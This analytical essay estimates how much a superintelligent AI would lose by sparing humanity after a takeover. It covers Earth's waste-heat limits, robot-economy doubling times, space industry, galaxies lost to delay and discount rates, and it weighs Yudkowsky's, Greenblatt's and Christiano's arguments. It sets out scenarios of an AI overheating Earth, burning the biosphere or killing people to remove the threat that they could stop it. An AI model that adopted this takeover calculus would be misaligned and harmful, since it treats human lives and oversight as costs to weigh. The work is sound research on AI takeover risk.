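| Waste heat (terawatts) | Average temperature | Multiple of the 3 K limit | Doublings past the 3 K limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,200 | 18°C | 1 | 0 |
| 220,000 | 100°C | 43 | 5.4 |
| 520,000 | 162°C | 100 | 6.6 |
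| 2,200,000 | 327°C | 420 | 8.7 |

Ordinary electronics fail somewhere around the third row, so a factor of 100 is a reasonable guess at how much power an AI gives up by keeping the planet cool. The guess needn't be very accurate, because even machines that could work at 327°C would allow only four times as much power, or two more doublings.

Among other simplifications, the formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapor that warm air holds, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam, who use the same energy balance, compared it with climate simulations of heavily industrialized regions. Their formula gave 0.36 K of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The gap is probably wider over the long run. Climate scientists expect about 3 K of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds roughly 4 watts of heating per square meter. Only about 2,000 terawatts of waste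 heat would have the same effect. That would lower the cap on industry by a factor of about 2.6 and add 1.4 doublings to what the AI gives up.

For the high rows of the table, the formula may give temperatures that are far too low. A planet with oceans can radiate only about 280 watts per square meter through its own water vapor, and Earth already absorbs nearly 240. If waste heat exceeded about a fifth of the absorbed sunlight, the temperature could keep rising until the oceans had evaporated.

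At 520,000 terawatts, boiling away the oceans would take more than 200 years, because water stores so much heat. The phrase "boiling the oceans", common in this debate, is therefore misleading about the first years. Hot air would kill people long before the oceans boiled away. If the top hundred meters of the sea took up all the heat, they would warm by about 9 K in a month, and the air over land could warm faster. If the AI could spread the same heat through the whole depth of the ocean, the water would warm by only a quarter of a degree. An AI that needed to exceed the limit for a few weeks could in principle store heat in the deep sea, though the pumps would have to be enormous.

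### From doublings to delay

Industry on a cool Earth would never reach 520,000 terawatts, so its later growth has to happen off Earth. The time the AI loses depends on when that growth can start, and can't be worked out from the factor of 100 alone.

Suppose factories in space become possible only once an unrestrained industry on Earth has grown to a hundred times the 3 K limit. A restrained AI that stayed at that limit would start in space with a hundredth of the capacity and need 6.6 doublings to catch up. This would delay it by 6.6 months if industry doubles every month, or 6.6 years if it doubles every year.

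Now suppose factories in space are ready when Earth reaches its limit, and the AI does all its further growing there. If space industry doubled as fast as industry on Earth, the delay would be close to zero. If each doubling took 10% longer in space, the delay over 6.6 doublings would be 0.66 of a doubling time on Earth. The table gives both cases (own arithmetic). Its second column shows how long industry takes to grow from today's 20 terawatts to the 3 K limit, which is also how long the AI has to get space industry working.

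| Doubling time | Time until the 3 K limit | Delay if space is not ready | Delay if space is ready but 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 8 days | 6.6 days | 16 hours |
| A week | 8 weeks | 6.6 weeks | 5 days |
| A month | 8 months | 6.6 months | 20 days |
| A year | 8 years | 6.6 years | 8 months |

A delay of a month is plausible if industry doubles in less than five days, even with a late start in space, or if it doubles monthly and moves into space early enough. It is not plausible if industry doubles once a year, unless space factories grow almost exactly as fast as those on Earth. Greenblatt's estimate of "very likely under a year" therefore depends on substantial assumptions about technology as well as heat.

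The table also shows why Christiano thought MIRI's views implied the shortest delay. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to very quickly invent manufacturing methods far better than ours. If its machines copy themselves in a day, sparing people delays it by days, so a more capable AI loses less time. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who think an indifferent AI would not give up even an hour.

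### How fast could a robot economy double?

The world economy now takes more than 20 years to double. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The supply of workers holds growth back because workers take much longer to produce. If factories could also make a substitute for almost every worker, output would grow in proportion to capital, and the essay suggests the economy might then double every month or so.

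AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar timescale from prices. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor paid $30 an hour, pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. This payback period is not a doubling time, because it leaves out the electricity, the repairs, and the mines and factories behind the robot. The $30 wage would also fall once robots were common. But the example shows that the price of a robot doesn't force growth to be slow.

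The research organization Forethought has done much of the recent work on this question. In its podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits that natural resources might set. They divide the change into three phases. First AIs direct human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. In the first phase the AI depends on human labor, so killing people would slow it down. Human survival starts to conflict seriously with fast growth only in the second phase.

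Growth might also speed up. *The industrial explosion* estimates that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If it doubles three times and the first doubling takes a year, industry would reach the 3 K limit, after eight doublings, in about five years, and each doubling would by then take only three months (own arithmetic). The yearly row of the table would then be too pessimistic, since industry would reach the heat limit only after growth had sped up.

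One reader of *The industrial explosion* replied that its minimum doubling time may be too low for solar-powered factories. A solar panel can't help build a second panel until it has collected the energy needed to make one. Today's panels take very roughly a year to do that. Better manufacturing or a better location would shorten this time. A good site on the ground averages about 200 watts of sunlight per square meter, while a panel at Mercury's distance from the Sun gets about 9,000. The same panel would collect that much energy there in around eight days (own arithmetic). An AI that relies on solar power would therefore have a strong reason to leave Earth early, regardless of its attitude toward people.

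### Moving industry into space

The best-known schedule for building a swarm comes from Armstrong and Sandberg, who worked out how quickly machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. They made five assumptions:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch, after all the losses in converting it and beaming it back to Mercury.
2. The project starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
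3. A tenth of the energy goes into throwing rock off the planet, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Processing and waste use up the rest.
4. Turning that rock into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years.
5. Half the rock is suitable.

The first square kilometer of collectors receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. Under these assumptions, 0.3 gigawatts goes into lifting rock, at 33 kilograms a second. Five years of lifting provides enough usable material for about 670 square kilometers of collectors, each of which then powers the same amount of lifting (own arithmetic). Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. Since the last rock needs five more years of processing, the swarm would be complete after about 36 years. The power doubles roughly every eight months, and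 most of the time is spent waiting for rock to be made into collectors. If processing took one year instead of five, dismantling Mercury would take only about ten years.

Armstrong and Sandberg call their assumptions conservative and say the details hardly matter, because growth this fast needs only a few rounds of mining and building. But someone who had rebuilt the model wrote, in the discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, that taking Mercury apart seemed unlikely, and tried asteroids and a closer swarm instead. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* also sets out to criticize the schedule.

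Heat is a serious problem for this plan to dismantle Mercury. In the model, processing and waste use 81 megajoules for every kilogram lifted. If all that energy turned to heat on Mercury during the final year of the dismantling, the planet's surface would have to glow at nearly 20,000 K, more than three times as hot as the Sun's (own arithmetic). Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the planet's core, but not this problem. The machines would have to do most of the processing elsewhere and let the departing rock carry heat away, or else take far longer.

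But an AI doesn't need a complete swarm to escape Earth's heat limit. An overheated Earth might support 520,000 terawatts, which is little more than a billionth of the Sun's output. Mercury's surface at 1,000 K could radiate eight times Earth's limit. The heat problem undermines the end of Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule but not the beginning, which is the part that matters for people on Earth.

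The AI could also start with much more than one square kilometer of collectors. If an industry at the 3 K limit put 1% of its power into launches from Earth and wasted nine-tenths of that, it could still lift seven million tonnes a day at 63 megajoules a kilogram. Ignoring the extra energy needed to reach Mercury's orbit, a month of launches could carry 54,000 square kilometers of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors, enough to skip roughly the first ten years of their schedule.

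Even so, if processing took five years, the swarm would need about another ten years to pass 520,000 terawatts. With machinery that slow, the delay could not be as short as a month. An AI whose factories on Earth doubled every month would presumably not take five years to make a mirror, so the two assumptions don't fit together well. But factories that work well on Earth might take years to adapt to vacuum, low gravity, and ores that nobody has mined before. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticizes forecasters for passing over this kind of problem and calls for more thought about what building a Dyson sphere takes. It quotes a prediction by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, that a civilization of superhuman AIs would probably have molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft near the speed of light within a year or two. If she is right, the delay is short, but if the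 first space factories take a decade, the AI has to choose between waiting and overheating the Earth.

Computing might move to space first, because data can be transmitted rather than shipped. One reader of Forethought's newsletter, commenting on a piece about data centers in space, expected people to build them for the free cooling and energy, and warned that there would be no real way to shut them down. Cooling does require radiators, because a computer in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat radiator at 300 K gives off about 920 watts per square meter, counting both sides, so a one-gigawatt data center would need only about 1.1 square kilometers of radiator. Its solar panels would take up nearly three times that area. If an AI used half its power for computing, moving its computers to orbit would double the total power it could use before reaching Earth's heat limit.

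### Cheaper ways to stay under the limit

The AI could also raise the limit by blocking sunlight with a shade in space or reflective particles high in the air. Blocking 5% would make room for another 6,100 terawatts of waste heat and more than double the power available to industry. It would also slightly reduce the light reaching crops.

Solar power on the ground heats the planet less than fusion does, because most of the light would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam show that the extra heat comes only from light the ground would otherwise have reflected. If the Earth reflects 30% of sunlight and the panels reflect 10%, the extra heat is just over a fifth of the light the panels take in. Industry could then capture about 23,000 terawatts of sunlight for the same 3 K of warming. But the panels would cover 15% of the planet, an area equal to half of all the land, so people might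 lose their farms even if warming stayed within that limit.

An AI that cared only about keeping people alive could skip all this, let the Earth heat up and keep them in shelters, an option Greenblatt raises. The previous section estimated that supplying eight billion people with food, air and everything else takes around 100 terawatts. Pumping that heat out of a shelter at 17°C into air at 162°C would take at least another 50 terawatts, and real machines might need four times that. Even then, the total would be less than a thousandth of the 520,000 terawatts that the AI gains by letting the planet overheat.

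Building the shelters is the larger job. At 50 tonnes per person, they would weigh 400 billion tonnes, about four times what the world economy extracts in a year. An industry 260 times the size of today's could produce that in under a week, if its material output had grown as much as its power use. So by the time the heat limit starts to constrain industry, sheltering everyone would delay an AI by days or weeks. The AI would have to begin before the air became dangerous and persuade or force eight billion people to move.

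### The biosphere as fuel

Soares added that an AI in a hurry might burn the living world for energy. He recalled that a square meter of biosphere holds about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area, but warned that he hadn't checked the figure in years.

He remembered correctly, at least for land. A common estimate puts all living things at about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in trees. Burning them would release around 2.1 × 10²² joules, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to the land surface in nine days. All the sunlight that falls on the planet supplies that much energy in 1.4 days (own arithmetic).

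The time the AI could save is at most the energy in the fuel divided by the rate at which industry uses energy. Burning the biosphere would power industry for 33 years at today's 20 terawatts, 47 days at the 3 K limit, and about 11 hours at a hundred times that limit. Christiano called the gain a rounding error next to the slowdown from keeping Earth livable. He would be wrong about an AI that still depended on fuel. If energy use doubled every month, growing from 20 terawatts to the 3 K limit would take about 2 × 10²² joules, and burning every forest could supply nearly all of that energy.

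But known coal reserves hold about as much energy as the biosphere, and they lie in thick seams, while the biosphere's fuel is spread thinly over continents and soaked in water. An AI with fusion or large solar farms would need neither. Heat from burning wood also counts against the same limit as any other heat, so an AI trying to keep the planet cool would gain nothing from burning the forests once it had other sources of power. For an AI with a finished swarm, all the fuel in the biosphere would provide only as much energy as the Sun emits in 55 millionths of a second.

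## What a delay costs

If keeping people alive slows an AI by a month, everything it does afterward happens a month later. The universe's expansion is speeding up, so every year some galaxies move out of reach of any probe that hasn't left yet. If those galaxies stayed within reach, the AI might not mind the delay.

### Three galaxies a year

Gravity holds a galaxy and its near neighbors together, but the space between separate groups of galaxies stretches. In the far future, the distances between groups will double about every 12 billion years. Beyond a certain distance, even light sent today would never arrive.

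The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that light leaving Earth now can reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away, and that about 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the limit at a redshift of about 1.8, which matches Ord's figure. Redshift measures how far the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already beyond the limit.

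The radius of the sphere, R, shrinks by one light year for every year that a light-speed probe waits. The volume depends on R³, so it shrinks three times as fast in proportion:

yearly loss = 3 / R = 3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to 5 billion. Slower probes lose the same share, because the sphere they can reach is smaller and shrinks proportionally more slowly. But they lose far fewer galaxies: a year's delay loses 0.4 of a galaxy at half the speed of light, and about 0.003 of a galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light.

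The table applies this rate to several delays, using this report's own arithmetic. The last column assumes 10²¹ reachable stars, the low end of Ord's range of 10²¹ to 10²³.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost, on average | Stars lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0004 | 20 million |
| A day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.01 | 500 million |
| A month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.3 | 15 billion |
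| A year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 | 180 billion |
| 6.6 years | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 20 | 1.2 trillion |
| A million years | 0.02% | 3 million | 180 quadrillion |

Greenblatt's estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, "well less than one billionth", therefore holds for the delays he expects. An AI would lose 0.015 billionths of its resources by waiting a month and 0.18 billionths by waiting a year. In the discussion below his notes, he allows for a delay of up to three years if the AI leaves the Earth undamaged. It would lose about half a billionth by waiting that long. Only the slowest case in the previous section, a delay of 6.6 years, would lose it more than a billionth.

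Greenblatt's figure of a trillionth for uploads looks too low. The AI would lose that fraction of its resources in a two-day delay, but he also says that rounding people up and scanning them would take about as long as moving them into shelters. If that took a month, the AI would lose 15 trillionths.

These losses are far larger than the resources needed to support people. If the AI permanently gave humanity the Sun and everything around it, it would give up one star out of at least 10²¹. It would lose as much by starting a fifth of a millisecond late. So an AI that wants the whole reachable universe has almost no reason to care how much sunlight people use, but much more reason to care how long they delay it.

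The calculation assumes that dark energy, which drives the universe's expansion, stays constant. Ord says measurements are consistent with this but don't yet rule out the alternatives. Under some of them, a civilization can reach an unlimited number of galaxies, and under others the universe tears itself apart within a finite time.

### Starlight going to waste

The best-known early argument about the losses from delay is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which points out that stars are burning fuel that nobody is using. This argument doesn't depend on galaxies receding. Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of about 10¹³ stars around our galaxy. If computers powered by those stars could run human minds, each second of delay in colonizing the supercluster would lose about 10²⁹ possible lives. If only biological humans counted, the figure would be 10¹³.

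Bostrom nevertheless told utilitarians to put safety ahead of speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This implies that a one-year delay loses less than a billionth of the future's value. By Ord's figures, it takes about 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable universe, so Bostrom's estimate was cautious.

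Starlight wasted during the delay could roughly double the loss in the table. A star with five billion years left gives off two ten-billionths of its remaining light in a year, almost exactly the share of galaxies that move out of reach in the same time. But this matters only if the AI depends on starlight. If it can use the energy in matter directly, for instance by dropping matter into black holes, the wasted light is a tiny part of the available energy.

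### The same number, two conclusions

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that even a small gain in speed would be worth having, because the AI could get to more galaxies before they are out of reach. The 11 hours that a large industry might save by burning the biosphere would gain the AI at least 230 million stars (own arithmetic). That is a negligible share of the total, but an indifferent AI would still burn the biosphere to get them.

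One commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted that the delay would make the AI lose only about a billionth of its resources, but still considered this a very large loss because it would include so many galaxies. By then, the commenter and Greenblatt disagreed only about whether an AI's concern for people would grow with its wealth.

Ord believes the relative loss is what matters for most purposes. In *The Precipice* (2020), he uses this to argue against "a grand strategy of haste" for humanity. But his argument doesn't carry over easily to an AI deciding whether to spare people, because he compares the delay with other things that scale with the size of the future. A year is worth waiting if it makes success more likely by one part in five billion, or improves what the civilization does in each galaxy by as much. Making a probe that travels near the speed of light two centimeters per second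 faster would also make up for a year's delay (own arithmetic). Sparing humanity, however, saves the same eight billion people however many galaxies the AI goes on to fill. An AI could also build the faster probes and kill everyone, which would give it the extra speed and avoid the delay.

The galaxies the AI loses by waiting are the ones at the edge, which its probes would reach last. Ord notes that anything traveling more than half the radius of the sphere can never return or send a message home. An AI that wants its resources connected can therefore use only about two billion galaxies, and it loses 0.4 of one for a year's delay. If it wants only our small group of 55 galaxies, which gravity holds together, it loses none.

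### What a discount rate does to the price

Everything so far assumes that the AI is as happy to have something in ten billion years as to have it today. An AI that prefers things sooner has a discount rate, r, and values something t years away at exp(−rt) times what it would be worth now. If a delay of d years pushes back everything the AI will ever get, it loses a fraction

1 − exp(−rd)

of the value. This comes on top of any galaxies that move out of reach.

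At a discount rate of 10% a year, which many businesses would consider ordinary, a month's delay loses about 0.8% of the value, more than 500 million times the loss from receding galaxies. The table, calculated for this report, shows how low the rate must be for a month's delay to matter little. Its last column shows how much of a takeover's value remains if the AI has to wait five years for the benefits.

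| Discount rate per year | Time for value to halve | Cost of a month's delay | Value left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 months | 8% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 7 years | 0.8% | 61% |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.08% | 95% |
| 0.0012% | 58,000 years | 1 in a million | 99.994% |
| 0.0000012% | 58 million years | 1 in a billion | nearly 100% |

Greenblatt recognizes this exception, saying that slight motives may not be enough if a month's delay reduces the value of an AI's resources by much more than one part in a million. But calling such an AI "impatient" is misleading, because the threshold is a discount rate of only 0.0012% a year. An AI at the threshold would give up something today to get slightly more than twice as much in 58,000 years, which is about ten times as long as people have had writing. To keep the loss from a month's delay under a billionth, the AI would have to be willing to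 wait 58 million years on similar terms, so the loss is negligible only for an extremely patient AI.

Discounting also shrinks the total value of what the AI could gain. At a discount rate of 0.0012% a year, the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, is worth almost nothing to the AI, so the value lies mainly in the Milky Way. At 10% a year, the total shrinks to about a hundred stars' worth, even if the AI's probes travel at the speed of light. If they travel at a tenth of that speed, nearly all the value is in the Sun's own planets. The Earth has half the rock in the inner solar system, so leaving it alone would then mean giving up a substantial part of what the AI wanted, even without a delay.

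The shape of the discounting matters as well as the rate. People often discount hyperbolically, meaning that value falls as 1 / (1 + kt), steeply at first and then more slowly. With k at 0.1 a year, a month's delay lowers the value of something available now by 0.8%, as before, but it lowers the value of a galaxy that the AI would reach in a billion years by less than a ten-billionth (own arithmetic). So an AI that discounted this way could be in a great hurry to build its first factories but hardly mind when it reached distant galaxies.

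### How patient would an AI be?

Some goals would make an AI very patient. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic point out that computing takes less energy in a colder universe, so the same energy could eventually do up to 10³⁰ times as much. A civilization that wanted as much computation as possible would expand early and then wait to compute. Ord puts the best time to start at about 1.4 trillion years from now, though he notes that other physicists dispute the benefit of waiting. Such an AI would still lose galaxies by expanding late, but it would have no other reason to object to a month's delay.

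Researchers have also tested the time preferences of existing language models, using small sums of money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another amount after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, and the fit improved in larger models. The paper excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, which may be a large omission. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't discount consistently.

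Even if a model's choices fit a clean discount curve, the model may only be copying human impatience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a researcher asked a model how it had made its choices. The model replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a discount rate typical of people in such experiments. This isn't strong evidence, because models are often wrong about how they produce their answers. Regardless, none of these results seems able to distinguish a discount rate of 0.001% a year from zero, and across that range the value lost to a month's delay falls from about a millionth of the total to almost nothing.

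### Would an impatient AI make a deal instead?

Greenblatt replies that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from taking over, especially if much of the value has faded by the time it succeeds, and it should be more willing to accept an offer from humans. If he is right, the AIs that take over will tend to be patient and would lose little by sparing people.

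The reply works for very impatient AIs. Suppose an AI has an even chance of taking over in five years, and humans offer it an immediate, secure share of what it would gain. With no discounting, it should accept any share above 50%. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it should accept anything above 30%, and at 100% a year, anything above a third of one percent (my arithmetic).

But at a discount rate of 1% a year, the AI would still hold out for nearly 48%, and at 0.0012% for 49.997%. Between those two rates, the AI loses between a millionth and nearly a thousandth of everything it values from a month's delay, and at most 5% from waiting five years for a takeover. Greenblatt's reply doesn't cover AIs in this range, which are impatient enough that sparing people would be a significant loss, yet have almost as much reason to take over as perfectly patient ones.

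Rapid growth weakens the reply further. If an AI's industry doubles every month, resources invested now grow at a continuous rate of over 800% a year. An AI that discounts at 10%, or even 100%, should still prefer a takeover that lets it start growing sooner over a small payment it can't reinvest. A deal that gave the AI its own factories and let it expand might satisfy an impatient AI, but it would also make a later takeover easier.

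### Other reasons to hurry

An AI with no preference for sooner over later might still act as though it had one if it thinks someone might stop it, because each extra month on Earth is another month in which that could happen. A constant chance h per year of losing everything has the same effect as a discount rate. A delay of d years reduces the expected value of the AI's future by a fraction 1 − exp(−hd). With a 1% yearly chance of defeat, a month's delay reduces it by 0.08%. Even with a yearly chance of one in 83,000, the reduction is one part in a million. The danger might end once the AI had spread beyond Earth, but most of the delay from sparing people would come before then. Rival AIs could increase the danger, and they could also turn a small delay into a large loss of market share or territory.

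Competition from alien civilizations would be a more distant reason for haste. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) considers how a civilization should expand if it expects alien competitors. Suppose that an AI that started on time would meet alien civilizations a billion light years away in every direction, with all of them spreading at nearly the speed of light. If it started a year late, the borders would be half a light year closer, and it would lose 1.5 billionths of its territory. That is eight times the share it would lose if it were alone. But its territory would contain only about four million galaxies, so it would lose less than a hundredth of a galaxy, which is less than it would lose if it were alone (own arithmetic, ignoring the expansion of space).

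For a patient AI, the threat from living humans might matter more than the delay they cause. A month's delay is as bad for it as a one-in-66-billion chance of losing everything. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could, using few resources, reduce its chance of serious trouble from humans to far less than one in a billion. But if the trouble meant total defeat, even a one-in-ten-billion chance would be worse for the AI than a six-month delay. Shulman adds that running several superintelligent guards for every person would take little energy compared with what people need to live.

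Killing people would also carry risks. A failed attempt might provoke the resistance the AI was trying to prevent, and Greenblatt suggests that sparing people could help it keep human allies during the transition. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to one part in 66 billion. An AI that cared only about the galaxies would have to decide mainly on whether living humans made its position more or less secure, since almost any effect on its security would outweigh the month's delay.

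## Why a low price does not move an indifferent agent

A patient AI that wants the whole reachable universe would give up less than a billionth of it by sparing humanity. Yudkowsky argues that an indifferent AI has no reason to give up even that much.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky uses the example of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth receives 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. For someone with $220,000, it would be a hundredth of a cent. Yudkowsky says Arnault would refuse if you asked him for the $77.18.

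Yudkowsky's argument works for any price above zero, including one far below $77. One reader objected that $77 is far too high because the AI would have the rest of the universe as well as the Sun. With 10²¹ stars in reach, the equivalent sum would be less than a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

### The principle

Suppose an AI will have resources R if it doesn't spare people, and that sparing them takes an amount c. Let U(R) measure how well resources R serve the AI's other goals, and let w be the value it places, on the same scale, on people surviving. Then it spares them if

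w > U(R) − U(R − c)

The right-hand side is the loss to the AI's other goals. When R is enormous, that loss can be tiny, so even a tiny w may exceed it. But for an indifferent AI, w is exactly zero. A larger R may shrink the loss, but the loss stays above zero as long as more resources always help a little, an assumption examined in the next section. So an indifferent AI picks whichever option is better for its other goals, however small the difference.

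If an indifferent AI lost exactly nothing by sparing people, it would have no preference, and we couldn't use the principle to predict what it would do. If living people were useful to it, the right-hand side would be negative and it would spare them without caring about them. An argument that an indifferent AI would let us live therefore has to show that the AI would lose nothing or benefit by doing so, not just that its loss would be small.

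Rich people ignore small gains because their time is worth more. Arnault would probably not cross the street for $77. *Major French food aid charity faces closure amid spiralling costs and demand* (Kovacs and Magrez, 2023) quotes a left-wing politician who said that Arnault earns 10 million euros in an hour and a half. At that rate he makes $77 in about a twenty-fifth of a second, so when he ignores such a sum, he is still choosing the option that serves him better.

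Deciding whether to leave Earth its sunlight wouldn't take an AI much computing power. If it ran a one-gigawatt data center for a whole year to decide, it would use as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in a fifth of a second (own arithmetic). The effort of thinking about us is therefore far too small to outweigh the gain from taking Earth's sunlight.

### Objections to the billionaire

Arnault does give money to charity. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, LVMH announced that it and the Arnault family would together donate 200 million euros to rebuild the cathedral. ABC News' *Notre Dame Cathedral's reopening spectacle capped a stellar year for luxury house* (2024) calls this Arnault's donation and the largest to the restoration, though some of the money presumably came from LVMH, which has other shareholders. In 2023 his family gave 10 million euros to Restos du cœur, a charity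 that feeds people in France. Kovacs and Magrez report that Forbes then estimated his wealth at more than 190 billion euros, so the gift was about one part in 19,000 of his fortune and over 100,000 times as much as $77.

One commenter on *The Sun is big* pointed out that anyone who expected a man as rich as Arnault to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another said Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection. An earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates and explained that Gates gives money away for his own purposes but still won't give it to you. Yudkowsky switched to Arnault because he expected readers to get stuck on Gates's philanthropy. In a clarification that MIRI published with the essay, Yudkowsky says he isn't denying that Arnault has ever done any good. He argues that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and that whether he wants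 to matters far more than his having $170 billion.

Arnault's donations don't contradict the principle, because he had some reason to support the causes he gave to, whether generosity or, as the politician suspected, publicity. But they make him a poor example of an indifferent agent. Hardly anyone is completely indifferent to strangers, and a rich man with many mild sympathies is more like the AI Christiano has in mind than the one Yudkowsky describes.

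Yudkowsky also considers a billionaire who gives money away at random. Arnault could make about 2.2 billion payments of $77 before he ran out of money. If each went to a different living person, you would have a better than one-in-four chance of getting one (own arithmetic). The argument therefore works only if possible causes far outnumber people. They surely do, since an AI could use a planet's worth of sunlight for a practically unlimited number of projects, and a random choice among them would almost never be to keep humans alive.

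Another commenter replied that, unlike other possible projects, humanity already exists, and the AI can't avoid choosing what happens to us. This is a good reason to expect the AI to consider whether to spare us, but we can't infer from it what an indifferent AI would decide.

Someone else imagined begging a future model, "GPT-100", to spare Earth. In this scenario, GPT-100 asks why humans deserve a planet more than GPT-99, GPT-98 and all its other predecessors, and points out that humans did little to preserve the Neanderthals. A reader answered that humans have a special place in history as the species that made AI possible. They were debating which of its ancestors an AI would care about, but an indifferent AI doesn't care about any of them.

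### Keeping what we have

Asking for a gift is different from asking to keep what you have. One critic of the Arnault analogy proposed a better one, in which you start a company that earns $77 a year. Arnault takes it over against your will and expands it until it earns $170 billion a year, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. The critic expected the real Arnault to agree, but admitted that a superintelligence might not.

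Most people would feel that you had a claim to the money, and Arnault might too. That feeling is a motive that an indifferent AI lacks. Earth's sunlight is worth the same to such an AI whether or not humans had it first.

The comparison also makes a second point, which doesn't depend on a sense of fairness. Arnault has to act for you to receive a gift, but you keep what you already have unless he acts to take it, and he may not think taking it is worth the trouble.

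Killing also seems much worse than refusing a request. A reader suggested asking instead whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. Almost nobody would, partly because people love their mothers and are horrified by murder, feelings an indifferent AI would not have.

The other reason is fear of what the other billionaires would think, and even an indifferent AI might have a similar fear. If it expected to meet powerful AIs from other civilizations, it might worry that they would refuse to deal with an AI that had killed its makers. In the inequality above, w would still be zero, but sparing people would bring a benefit that might outweigh the resources it used. The same reader thought an AI could need millions of years to be sure that no such AIs existed.

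One critic replied that a superintelligence would regard humans as "type of rocks", unable to negotiate. Another compared killing humans to cheating a player who cooperates no matter what you do, which might not make other players expect to be cheated too. Nobody knows how much a reputation for sparing humans would be worth. But the reputation argument is at least the right kind, because it proposes a way an indifferent AI could gain something by letting people live.

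### Would it bother to harm us?

Soares and the critic who compared humanity to Costa Rica both expect an AI to weigh what it could get from us against the effort of taking it, but the critic thought people would survive that test. He listed three costs of taking someone apart for their atoms:

- The victim will fight back.
- Laws and norms against such attacks may have force behind them.
- Other agents, including other AIs, will fear and distrust the attacker.

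He thought the benefit would be smaller still, since the AI could find nearly perfect substitutes for those atoms elsewhere.

He is right about the benefit if the AI wants only our bodies. The fat and protein in an average person hold very roughly 500 megajoules, as much energy as 15 liters of gasoline. All eight billion of us hold about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules, as much as Earth receives from the Sun in 23 seconds (own arithmetic). If catching and processing a person took more than 500 megajoules, the AI would lose energy by doing it.

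Critics answered that a misaligned AI would lose almost nothing by killing everyone. In a scenario that Yudkowsky often describes, a superintelligence uses advanced nanotechnology to kill everyone at nearly the same moment, before anyone can fight. The Costa Rica critic doubted this because he expected such technology to develop gradually, giving society time to build defenses. He also expected AIs to be subject to a legal system that other AIs enforced.

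Those are reasons to think that an AI might never take over. Once it has effectively all the power, humans have much less left to resist it with. If a final attack took as much energy as a one-gigawatt data center uses in a year, that would be 4 megajoules per person, less than 1% of the energy in a human body.

Resistance could also make an attack more likely. If people fight only when attacked, the threat of a fight discourages the AI from attacking. But if they might also sabotage its factories or build a rival AI, it has a reason to strike first.

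### Harm as a by-product

The effort of attacking people might deter an AI from doing so, but it can't protect them from harm that is a by-product of the AI's other work. Schmidhuber was right that people don't kill ants just because ants are less clever, but as one commenter on *The Sun is big* put it, we don't carefully move ants out of the way before pouring cement.

The table compares four ways an AI might harm people, using figures from earlier sections where they exist.

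| What the AI does | What it gains | Extra effort to harm people | Extra effort to spare them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses human bodies as fuel | 4 × 10¹⁸ joules, once | Finding and killing everyone | None |
| Burns the biosphere | 2 × 10²² joules, once | Harvesting and drying plants across whole continents | None |
| Lets industry overheat the Earth | Up to about 100 times as much power on Earth | None | Limiting its industry, or building shelters |
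| Completes a swarm around the Sun | 175,000 terawatts for as long as the Sun shines | None | Keeping a hole pointed at Earth, or sending light there |

An AI unwilling to make any effort for humans would leave them alone in the first two rows but kill them in the last two, because it wouldn't limit its industry or leave a gap for Earth. An AI that never thought about humans would have the same effects.

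The gains in the last two rows are also much larger, and the AI would get them from machines it was building anyway.

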